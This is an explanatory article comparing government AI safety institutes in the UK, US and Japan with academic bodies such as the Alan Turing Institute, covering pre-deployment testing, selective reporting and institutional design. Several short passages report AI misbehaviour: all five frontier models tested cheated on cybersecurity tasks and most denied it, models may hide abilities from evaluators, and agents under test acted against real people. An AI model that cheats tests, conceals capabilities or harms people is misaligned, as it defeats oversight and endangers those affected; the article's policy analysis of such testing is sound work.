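# Government AI safety institutes: why states create them and how their mandates differ from those of academic institutes

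## What a government AI safety institute is

A government AI safety institute is a state body with technical staff that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so that ministers and officials have their own information about the risks. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. The names vary and keep changing. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body is a center within the federal measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and has also dropped "safety" from its name.

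Several countries that created AI safety institutes were already funding academic AI institutes. The UK had the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI, founded in 2015. Canada had Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Public money pays for much of these institutes' work, universities run them or work closely with them, and their researchers largely choose their own questions and publish the answers. Both kinds of institute hire people with similar training to do AI research, so a government's reasons for wanting both need explaining.

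Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace government AI safety institutes to a British task force. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. By September this had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, which then became AISI. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, calls AISI the world's first state-sponsored organisation for the safety of advanced AI and says its main job is to test new types of model before and after release.

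### Frontier models, evaluations and pre-deployment testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that one model can write a program, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. The Bletchley Declaration, which the governments at the 2023 summit signed, placed the frontier at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models count as frontier therefore changes over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, was a frontier model when it came out in June 2024 but is far below the frontier in late 2026.

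Other developers also catch up quickly. In a 2026 comparison of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The models that an institute with a frontier mandate has to study therefore change several times a year.

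An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. One example is DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026 under an agreement with the US center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 chemistry questions that experts chose and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are "dual-use" because the same procedure, such as one for synthesising a protein, might lead to a good material or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best models. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered it.

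The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. Governments want to know how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning how much further a novice could get with its help than without it, and a correct test answer does not show that a novice could make the substance in a laboratory. The finding about refusals is more direct evidence because it concerns what the models did when a question looked risky. Scale keeps the questions private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on the familiar questions without getting better at the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argues that governments need their own tests for this reason. Scale builds tests and so has a commercial interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound.

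In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. Anthropic, for instance, worked with AISI on a safety evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and the American institute also received the results. A developer that learns of a weakness at this stage can still fix it or delay the release. After launch, people are already using the model, and if its weights are public, nobody can withdraw them.

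Testing before release also requires the developer's cooperation, because an outside tester cannot examine an unreleased closed model until the company grants access. The US center's assessment of GLM-5.2, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its news, did not require this cooperation because the Chinese company Z.ai had released the model with open weights in June 2026.

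### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the UK, US and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave. All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers.

Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, since a company that refused a voluntary request might face stronger enforcement later. It may also have given them sensitive information from other agencies that no outside group could obtain. Both points are conjecture, though plausible. "Technical" means that the institutes had specialists at their core who could build and run the tests themselves. AISI, for example, recruited Geoffrey Irving, a researcher known for his work on how humans might supervise AI systems by having them debate each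 other.

The first institutes were deliberately limited to advanced general-purpose models, whose risks cut across departments and whose abilities change faster than a typical policy area. An AI tool that reads X-rays is a matter for health regulators, and one that screens job applicants is a matter for those who enforce employment law. Araujo and colleagues argue that AI policy as a whole is too large for one such body and that a small specialist staff can keep up better. They also report that some analysts criticise this specialisation for leaving out fairness and bias, or national competitiveness. Whether that is a fault depends on whether another part of the state covers those subjects.

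Without regulatory powers, an institute could test a model and tell a minister that it was dangerous, but it could not fine the developer or stop the release. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this, because a body that imposes no penalties needs less procedure and attracts less political conflict, so its staff can concentrate on technical work. However, it depends on companies' willingness to give it access.

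Within these limits the institutes had three functions:

- **Research** covered the building of evaluations and the study of how to make models safer. AISI published Inspect, an open-source framework for running tests, and explored "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- **Standards** work turned such methods into guidelines for industry and other governments. The US institute drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the Japanese one matched its country's AI guidelines for business to NIST's framework for AI risk.
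- **Cooperation** meant acting as a bridge between governments, companies and researchers. In August 2024, for example, the US institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Evaluations are part of all this work. A test that AISI designs as research can later become the basis of a standard, and two governments that use the same test can compare their results. The new bodies shared their functions with other organisations. Araujo and colleagues note that in the UK, the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, remained responsible for setting standards, while AISI worked on methods that might feed into them.

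The three institutes' mandates were more alike than their output. By October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues published their study, only the British institute had released significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had the most detailed plans. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development and intended to draw on its foreign partners' evaluations.

That was the position in 2024, and two years later the institutes are still technical bodies within government. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026) said AISI had over a hundred technical experts. The institutes' focus on safety has weakened, at least in the United States, where NIST now also tasks the center with assessing rival countries' AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

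### The main bodies in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Founded | Current name | Host organisation | Regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office, under a transfer announced in July 2026 | No |
| US | November 2023 (announced) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No |
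| Japan | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | No |
| EU | Early 2024 | AI Office | European Commission | Yes |

AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its July 2026 fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government transfers responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. AISI still has no power to regulate. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but as Rough notes, the government has not introduced legislation to create them.

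The American name follows a presidential order of September 2026. According to NIST's *Super intelligence*, the order directed the agency to use that term in its communications. The center's agreements with developers and NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

Japan's institute is shared among more parts of its government than the other three. Its secretariat is in the IPA, an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. Japan's Cabinet Office lists three tasks for the institute, none of which involves enforcement: studying safety standards, studying how to carry out evaluations, and working with counterparts abroad.

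The EU's AI Office is the exception in the last column because it enforces the EU's AI Act, in addition to having an AI safety unit and evaluating general-purpose models. The table leaves out some smaller or less settled cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, names Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as further countries with equivalent institutes in its AI policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

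### How academic institutes differ

Government AI safety institutes and academic institutes both do research and publish it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a "research organisation in the heart of the UK government". It gives grants to outside researchers, releases many of its testing tools publicly, and has published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The two kinds of institute also share some people, such as Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila and sits on AISI's advisory board.

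Government and academic institutes differ in what their research is for and who decides its subject. AISI studies questions a government might have to worry about, such as how much AI systems can help with cyber-attacks, whether they could copy themselves without permission, and how people could keep control of a system that does not fully share their aims. Researchers at the Turing or Mila can study these questions too, but they can also work on medical imaging or the mathematics of learning, whether or not a minister wants the result. An academic institute answers primarily to its field and trains students for it, while a government institute writes primarily for officials.

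The US National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, also funds AI institutes. Each is a group of universities that share a grant and work on a theme such as weather forecasting or education. Their findings may be useful to the government, but the center at NIST is responsible for examining new frontier models for national security risks.

In July 2025, the UK government answered a parliamentary question about the remits of AISI and the Turing. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) wrote that AISI exists "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". She described the Turing as the national institute for data science and AI, whose aims are world-class research, training and an informed public conversation. She called their work complementary.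 She also said that the Secretary of State had proposed shifting the Turing's remit towards national security, defence and sovereignty, which would bring it closer to AISI's, and that the Turing, as an independent organisation, was handling the change internally. AISI was then part of Clark's own department, so changing its remit would not have required negotiating with an independent body.

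## Why governments want their own scientists on advanced AI

The argument for scientists inside government is older than AISI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Facial recognition and deepfakes had spread before officials understood them. Governments usually got their information by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought "too ad-hoc and slow".

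Proponents have argued that governments should do much of the work of measuring advanced AI themselves, for three reasons. Officials who set the questions are more likely to get answers they can use. The staff who do the measuring can also advise the rest of government on other fast-moving technologies. And a government that owns its tools can use them for new questions without depending on a supplier.

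Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without better measurement, new AI systems would surprise policymakers, who would then make hurried laws. Fifteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding document, the UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The document gives the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances. The British government founded the institute and put off legislation, rather than making the hurried laws that Whittlestone and Clark had predicted.

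The institute also went further than the 2021 proposal, in which Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information and expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy. AISI was to test models before launch, so the UK needed stronger reasons than they had given.

### Developers know more than governments do

The most common argument for government scientists concerns information:

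1. A developer knows more about its model than any government does.
2. The developer has reasons to report selectively.
3. A government that relies on the developer's reports will therefore misjudge the risks, so it needs people of its own to check them.

In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the companies that built them. The UK government complained that these tests had no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify the results.

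Sunak (2023) supported the second premise by pointing to competition. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which announced the institute, he said that developers had an incentive to build the best models quickest and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". A company can report selectively without lying, because it chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which runs to write up.

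Companies also have reasons to be candid. A developer that hides a danger may face worse consequences later than one that admits it, and an honest developer benefits when an outside tester can confirm its results. This may be why OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the US center more money and support, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. The second premise still holds if only some developers sometimes slant their reports.

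*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that without visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Its main remedies are laws that compel reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and that protect whistleblowers. Such laws could give officials much of the visibility they lack without a government laboratory. But the paper also says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Someone in government therefore has to judge what a reported score means, and someone has to rerun the test if the reports are untrustworthy.

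An outside tester can also run the same test on every developer's models. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. If one company had reported this about its own model, officials could not have known whether other companies' models did the same.

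### What selective reporting does to a test result

An invented example shows how much the choice of tester can matter. Suppose officials think that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models of this kind, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 80 | 90 | 170 |
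| Test clears the model | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 47%. Of the 830 cleared models, 20 are dangerous, so a negative result lowers that probability to about 2%.

A flag is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right, because safe models are far more common than unsafe ones, so it makes sense to run a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability that the model is unsafe to about 88%. Someone must be able to design the second test and run it before the release date.

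If the developer does the testing instead, it could try three versions of the test, with different prompts or tools, and report a clean result if any version gives one. If the versions err independently, a dangerous model passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A safe model almost always passes at least one. After a clean report, officials should then estimate about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, more than twice the figure for a single test reported whatever its result. If the developer tries ten versions, the figure is about 9%, and the clean report gives officials almost no information, although every number in it may be true. Real versions of a test tend to miss the same models, so the effect would usually be smaller.

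A developer can also keep quiet about a bad result. If officials know that it ran the test, they can infer the result from its silence. But suppose half of all developers never run the test. Of the 1,000 models, 500 are then untested, and 50 of those are dangerous. Another 85 are tested and flagged, and 40 of those are dangerous. If officials hear nothing about any of these 585 models, they can infer only that each has about a 15% chance of being dangerous (90 of 585). If a developer had reported the flag, they would have put the chance at 47% (40 of 85).

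A tester with no stake in the answer, whether from government or elsewhere, would get the original 47% and 2% again by fixing the method in advance and seeing every run. Requiring developers to register their tests beforehand, as medical researchers register drug trials, would partly achieve the same thing.

None of this makes the test more accurate. The UK government acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate a system's abilities, and said AISI would not declare any system "safe". If a model cheats or hides its abilities, the test may catch far fewer than 80% of dangerous models, whoever runs it.

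### Safety testing as a public good

Much safety testing is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep others from benefiting. If a tester discovers that a model can help criminals break into hospitals, every hospital benefits from the warning. The developer that pays for the test gets only a small part of the benefit and may lose sales because of the result, so developers will do less testing than the public would want.

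Universities do not have that conflict, but they often lack access to the models, and academic careers reward new findings more than repeating old tests. The state should therefore make sure the testing happens. AISI's founding document accordingly commits it to research that academia and industry cannot or do not take on.

Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition as an example of how researchers and a government agency can divide the work. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades, which built on a dataset and a method from NIST, tested commercial systems from five companies, including IBM and Microsoft. It found that the systems performed differently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST broadened the work, testing more than a hundred systems and adding 1,200 pages of technical analysis.

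AISI's testing software, Inspect, is a newer public good of this kind. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

This argument supports public funding for testing, but not necessarily government scientists, since states pay for many public goods through grants and contracts. Some testing is also not a public good. A bank, for example, will pay to find out whether its own chatbot is reliable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of up to $276 billion for the global market in AI assurance by 2030. Such forecasts deserve caution, but they suggest that companies will buy a good deal of testing for themselves. Companies are unlikely to buy tests that mainly benefit others.

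Public bodies can also undersupply the good. ABC News reports that the US center has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. Officials may still learn from unpublished findings, but hospitals, foreign governments and other researchers cannot.

### Grant rounds are slow

An academic who wants to study a new model usually has to apply for a grant, wait for the decision, hire people, do the work and submit it to a journal. This can easily take two years, but developers release more advanced models every few months. A government that waits for the published literature will therefore learn about models that few people still use. A permanent team that already has staff and computers can start studying a new model as soon as it has access.

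The British task force that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a government can build such a team quickly. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that in June of that year the technology department, with about 1,500 civil servants, had employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in the field. Hogarth (2023), the task force's chair, put the total at 150 years by the end of October, and within a year of his arrival AISI had over 30 technical researchers. Years of experience measure hiring rather than research results, but few departments recruit scarce specialists at that rate.

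The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

Academic AI research is faster than the grant cycle suggests, because researchers post papers online before peer review. Whittlestone and Clark counted on this openness when they proposed that governments track the field. Non-profit organisations can be faster still. Before the British task force recruited it as a partner, ARC Evals, now METR, had tested unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

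Governments also lose time to leadership turnover in ways that outside bodies may not. The US center's new director, appointed in April 2026, left within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident it reported in August 2026, in which AI agents under test took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI staff restricted the agents' internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of the work around the start of October. The pause was prudent, and a university would have needed one too. The argument from speed is a good reason for a permanent team with steady funding, but that team could sit outside government.

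### Weapons, cyberattack and classified knowledge

For some risks the UK made a much stronger claim, that nobody but a government could do the work. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. To judge whether a model helps someone build a weapon or attack a protected network, a tester must know which steps are hard and which defences are in place.
2. Some of that knowledge is secret, and only governments have it.
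3. Only governments can therefore run these tests.

Sunak said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The reason given in the founding document is that this requires "very sensitive knowledge". The Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board already included Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser.

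The first premise is convincing, because a tester who does not know what usually stops an amateur cannot tell a harmless textbook answer from one that supplies what the amateur lacks. A public test that listed what amateurs lack would itself be dangerous.

The second premise is too strong, because governments share secrets with vetted outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres as independent assessors of frontier AI. Its candidates include two centres that belong to universities, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Department of Defense. Testers can also learn something about weapons risks from open science, as Scale did with its DualChem chemistry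 questions.

Even if the conclusion is right, it leaves open which part of government should do the testing. In June 2026 a US presidential order, EO 14409, set up a classified assessment of AI models' hacking abilities and gave a central role to a long-established agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers who take part let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them. The NSA seems keen on the role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, describes the agency as a key participant in the voluntary testing programme.

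The Federation of American Scientists objects that when one agency both sets and applies a secret standard, no outside expert can catch its mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the design, but in making it the Federation concedes that an existing agency can run the tests. The need for secret knowledge gives the state a strong reason to keep control of some testing, but little reason to found an institute.

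### Bargaining with companies and other states

A state that employs good scientists should get more from companies and allies than one that does not. Its scientists can find faults that a developer missed and recognize evasive answers. Without that expertise, a government has little to bargain with except money and the threat of regulation. Other governments will also share more with a partner that has its own findings to offer in return. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments with better data would have more say in what the field measures.

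The UK's AISI could also help rival developers share information about risks. Competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell each other, but AISI could pass such information between them as a "trusted intermediary". There is some evidence that the exchange works. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's testing before release has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers receive this expert advice for free.

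This bargaining power proved limited in September 2026, when the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing *Politico*). A senior US official said the reason was that "they're American companies". AISI's three years of experience and good reputation did not prevent the request.

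The Trump administration soon reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Expertise may have helped if American officials or the companies valued the British tests, but ordinary diplomacy would explain the reversal equally well. Either way, a government with authority over the companies could suspend the UK's access just by asking. Expertise helps a state negotiate, but it cannot make up for having neither the companies nor a law requiring access.

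### Less flattering explanations

Governments also had reasons that policy papers mention less often, such as prestige. Sunak announced the "world's first AI Safety Institute" six days before he hosted the world's first AI safety summit. In the same speech, he said the UK was spending more on AI safety than any other country and doing far more to keep its people safe.

The scientists were useful at the summit, which opened with demonstrations by the task force. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) later described the demonstrations as a way to ground the discussion in evidence. They also gave the host a large say in which evidence the other governments saw first. AISI later housed the secretariat for the scientific report that the summit commissioned from Yoshua Bengio. About ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. None of this is improper, but a government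 seeking influence over international AI policy would have done much the same.

The UK government also wanted to attract industry. Sunak said leadership in safe AI would bring "new jobs and investment", and in AISI's founding document the government promised to make the UK a "global hub" for safety research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this has begun to happen. They credit the organisations that have grown up around AISI and the summit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy, though they do not separate AISI's contribution from growth that would have happened anyway.

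The most serious charge is that the institute was a way to delay regulation. Sunak said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of AI "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), and said that it ignored years of research on how the technology works and how to reduce its risks. According to Bracknell News, Sunak said at the end of the summit that binding requirements would probably be necessary but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws. Araujo and colleagues record a related worry that a comfortable voluntary relationship between institutes and companies may weaken support for effective regulation.

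The British record fits this charge, because three years later the UK still has no law for frontier developers, but it does not show that AISI is the cause. A government that disliked regulation could have chosen to have neither a law nor an institute, and the EU has both a law and an office that evaluates models. Prestige does not explain everything either. The Labour government that took office in 2024 had no reason to protect Sunak's reputation, yet it kept AISI and decided to move it to the Cabinet Office. The motives were probably mixed. A politician's wish for prestige does not weaken the argument about information, but it is a reason to check whether an institute still gets money and access after the summit.

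### Could the state buy the work instead?

The main objection is that governments could get the tests and advice they need without employing the scientists themselves. Universities and non-profit evaluators could do some of the work under contract, and existing intelligence agencies and standards bodies could do the rest.

The UK did bring in a good deal of outside expertise. Within its first three months, the Frontier AI Taskforce had agreements with ARC Evals, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the Center for AI Safety, and was working with researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. By the end of October it had 11 partners. Whittlestone and Clark had recommended this kind of mixture, in which outsiders supply expertise that the government lacks, while the government sets the objectives and keeps the core data and tools.

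That division requires the government to understand what it is buying. In the invented example above, an official needs to know whether a clean report comes from one run or the best of ten. A department with one AI researcher would struggle to ask every contractor this, let alone check the answers. Contractors' own interests may also be a problem. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not measure AI themselves, companies would probably fund organisations that measured it in ways that suited the companies. Non-profits such as METR can avoid developers' money but still depend on developers for access to their models.

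Universities have both problems to a lesser degree, and some already had public money for AI research. But their researchers choose their own questions, so a minister who needs a quick answer about a particular model cannot require them to provide one. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, complained that the Alan Turing Institute was not keeping the UK at the forefront of AI.

A minister cannot easily silence outside evaluators, which gives them a clear advantage over government scientists. Officials at the US center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics quoted by ABC News fear that the center's findings could be softened to suit the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. AISI's founding document promises evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but a government that hopes to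 attract AI companies has commercial interests of its own. Its scientists act as a check on developers, but the government itself also needs outside scrutiny.

Existing agencies are a more serious alternative than contractors because they have official standing and permanent staff. A signals-intelligence agency also has classified information and secure buildings, but it is a poor fit for the rest of the job. Much of its work cannot be published, and its expertise is in cybersecurity rather than in how chatbots persuade people. It also breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting its own country's, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether it would exploit a newly discovered flaw. Britain divides the work between agencies. AISI had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends against attacks, when it rebuilt the security of its tests in 2026.

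A standards body is a better fit, as NIST's tests of facial recognition showed. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform for evaluating AI models, which uses exclusive data to grade performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The US center is a new team inside this old agency. Whittlestone and Clark considered extra money for teams in existing agencies the minimal version of their proposal, and an entirely new department the ambitious one. They also warned that new bodies may end up poorly connected to the officials who make decisions.

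Araujo and colleagues defend some duplication, arguing that an extra institution adds a line of defence and that an institute can help other agencies build their own expertise. They are less sure that every country needs one. Most institutes run general evaluations that are not specific to their own country, so each new one is likely to add less than the last. They suggest that countries specialise or that neighbours share a regional institute. A small state that takes this advice saves money but depends on its partners' willingness to share, which can change suddenly, as the UK found in September 2026.

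Two of the arguments survive the objection. The argument about information still requires some scientists on the state's own staff, because a government cannot contract out its judgement of whether to believe a contractor. A government also cannot easily send a university to negotiate with a developer or an ally, though the events of September 2026 suggest that expertise counts for less in such talks than its supporters hoped. The arguments for public money and a permanent team are sound, but a well-funded non-profit could provide both. Secret knowledge requires state control, which an intelligence agency can provide. The surviving arguments support a fairly small group of experts inside government who can run important tests themselves and judge everyone else's. Being good enough to do both matters more than whether they work in a new institute or an old agency.

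## How an academic AI institute works: the Alan Turing Institute

The British government had been paying for the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science, for eight years when it began recruiting frontier AI researchers in 2023. The institute came out of the enthusiasm for "big data" in the early 2010s. In the 2014 Budget the chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for an institute in memory of Turing, the mathematician and codebreaker. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that gives grants to university researchers, held a competition for partners. More than 20 universities applied, and EPSRC chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London (UCL).

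The institute opened in 2015 with its headquarters in the British Library. When the government added AI to the institute's remit in 2017, the founding universities had already decided how to run it.

### Members, trustees and money

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. Its members are EPSRC and the five founding universities. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), its charitable object is to advance education in the data sciences for the good of the public, chiefly by doing research, sharing knowledge and involving the public in the subject. Work on heart disease, Arctic ice or police use of facial recognition fits that object. Testing a chatbot for hacking ability would also fit, but the object does not give it priority over other work.

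The trustees set the strategy, approve the budget and appoint the chief executive. Each founding member has a right to one seat on the board, which the board fills from the member's shortlist. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees, and the chair, who is also independent, has a casting vote. Ministers have no seat, and in 2025 even EPSRC's representative was an adviser rather than a trustee.

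These rules date from February 2024. Under the original agreement, every trustee had a veto and the board took part in operational decisions. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found that this had made some decisions slow and difficult. Vetoes can block many proposals that a majority would accept. If five trustees each independently accept 90% of proposals, all five will accept only 59% of them, while a majority will accept 99%. Real trustees talk to each other and compromise, which would narrow the gap but also take time.

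In the year to March 2025 the institute's income was £49.0 million. EPSRC's core grant, which mainly covers running costs such as rent, management and computing, made up £17.8 million of it. Another £14.4 million came through a subsidiary that receives the income from defence and security work. Most of the rest came from project grants and research partners. The institute spent £58.1 million, a quarter of it on grants to partner institutions, and covered the shortfall from its reserves.

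### How projects start and who works on them

Because the core grant pays for little research directly, a project usually needs an academic who wants to do it and a funder who will pay. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, gave £10 million for a programme on data in engineering, which produced software that Rolls-Royce uses to design jet engines. The institute has also worked on fraud detection with Accenture and on air traffic control with the UK's national air traffic service. It took on several hundred projects in the five years before EPSRC's review.

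Many of the academics were "Turing fellows", who kept their main post at a university and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. Their universities decided whether to promote them, and British universities promote people largely for publications, grants and teaching. A fellow who spent six months on a confidential briefing for officials would have had little to show a promotion committee.

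The institute also employs its own staff. Some are researchers on fixed-term contracts, such as the one advertised in 2026 for work on the cyber-defence of critical infrastructure. Others belong to the Research Engineering Group, whose software specialists help researchers turn their methods into working tools. EPSRC's panel thought that no university and few companies could match this team. The panel judged the institute as a whole on the quality of its programme, its strategy, its leadership and what it added to British research.

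These arrangements lead to broad research, because partners bring different subjects and funders bring different problems. They also encourage open publication, because academics need papers for their careers and an educational charity can easily justify giving its results away. One example is Aardvark, a weather-forecasting system that researchers described in *Nature*. It replaces the whole chain of forecasting software with a single AI model, runs on a desktop computer and is about as accurate globally as the main American forecasting system. The *Turing Way*, a free online handbook on reproducible and ethical data science, has had more than 400 contributors.

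Training is part of the charitable object and also suits the universities. In the institute's Data Study Groups, PhD students work intensively for a short period on a problem from a company or public body. By 2023, more than 1,000 people had taken part.

### Why an urgent question has to wait

In early 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether the newest language models could help criminals break into hospital networks could have asked the Alan Turing Institute, but could not have ordered it to find out. EPSRC could have attached the question to its next grant, but it was then renewing core funding one year at a time, and most of that money went on the institute's running costs.

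Even with a willing chief executive, the institute would have needed people to do the work. The fellows who understood language models had other projects and other employers, and the research engineers were busy with work already paid for. The institute would have had to agree a contract with the department, recruit researchers and perhaps negotiate with their universities. If it had needed to drop other work, a trustee could have vetoed the change. Each step is reasonable in a body that protects researchers' independence, but together they might take longer than the time between one generation of models and the next.

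The institute's record on urgent requests is mixed. A former government insider told one of its critics that a technical analysis on Covid took 18 months, by which time it was useless, and that a competent team could have done it in one month. This account comes from a single unnamed source. EPSRC's panel, however, praised the institute's joint laboratory with the Royal Statistical Society, which brought experts together to answer the government's questions about the pandemic. The panel heard that some departments trusted the institute for advice, while others found that it could not respond quickly enough.

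In spring 2025 the institute also finished a government commission in six weeks. A team built a language model small enough to run on a laptop and trained it to answer health queries based on people's symptoms and medical histories. According to the institute, it performed about as well as the best large models of the time. The team published the code. The project avoided most of the usual delays because the government had paid for work on one narrow question and the institute had assigned its own staff.

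EPSRC's panel thought that regular advice to government would need "a different staffing and operational model", a mandate from higher up and significant extra money. The panel finished its report in December 2023, a month after the government set up AISI, which had all three.

### The critics

The best-known attack on the institute came in June 2023 from Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, in a report from Blair's think tank. They wrote that existing government channels had "failed to anticipate the trajectory of progress", and that advisers had not noticed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, or its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023) reported that they wanted to wind down the Turing's functions and create a national laboratory,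 a "Cern for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly.

AISI was not modelled on this proposal. The laboratory was meant to reduce the UK's reliance on Google DeepMind for AI research, whereas AISI mainly tests models that companies build. The government had also announced its task force two months before the report. But Blair and Hague did argue that the state needed sources of foresight about AI beyond a research council and a group of universities.

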